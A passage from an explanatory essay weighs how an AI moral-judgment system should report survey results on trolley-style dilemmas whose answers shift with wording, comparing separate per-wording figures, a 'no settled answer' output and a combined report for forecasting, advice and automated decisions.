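| Separate answers | Can predict a survey that uses either wording | Can show the user how much the description matters | Can't act until someone chooses a description |
| No settled answer | Has no forecast | Can explain why neither choice would be a mistake | Needs a fallback rule |

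The automated system has the hardest decision, because the trolley keeps moving while it decides. If 60% favor pulling the switch, a system that acts on any majority will pull it, while one that requires two-thirds will leave the five to die. The percentage can't justify either threshold, or even show that the system should pull the switch, since an act can be permissible without being required.

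Giving an automated decision system a separate answer for each wording creates a hidden risk, because its software has to describe the situation in one wording or another, perhaps as "five fatalities avoided" or "one fatality caused". A programmer who chose one label for convenience could settle a question of life and death without realising it. If the output is "no settled answer", the system at least can't act until somebody openly writes a fallback rule, which the people affected can then object to. Talat and colleagues point out that some legal systems, including the EU's, let citizens challenge automated decisions that affect their rights. To do so, citizens need a stated reason to dispute, which an output of "60%" doesn't provide.

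For slower decisions, a person can be the fallback. In the kidney interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 17 of the 20 participants wanted AI used cautiously and with significant human oversight. But the framing problem remains, because the person also reads a description of the patients that someone has worded.

### Giving all three at once

A developer could avoid choosing among the three reports by printing them together. They don't contradict each other, because the first two describe people and the third describes the case. For example, 60 per cent of people can hold a view on a question that has no correct answer.

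The objection is that the combined report lets users choose whichever answer suits them, which is what made framing a problem for advice. It gives them four answers to choose from, where rewording the question gave them two. Someone who wants to pull the switch can accurately quote 80%, and someone who wants to leave it alone can just as accurately quote 40%. A politician who needs a mandate can quote 60%, and an official who would rather not decide can quote "no settled answer".

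The combined report is also a frame, because it has to put something first. A reader who sees 80% before 40% may reach a different verdict than one who sees 40% first. An automated system that receives all three will still act on only the one its programmer chose.

Developers can reply that they would decide in advance which output to put first for each use. A forecaster would see the separate figures first. Someone seeking advice would see the reasons on each side and whether anything settles the matter, with the percentages underneath. An automated system would receive a rule approved by named people who could defend it. This answers much of the objection, but it abandons the idea that one report can serve everyone, and it works only if developers know how people will use the output. Delphi's developers built it to predict crowdworkers' judgments and warned users not to take its answers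 as advice. But researchers have since used its predictions of what people would call wrong to help steer software agents away from harmful actions in a text-based game.
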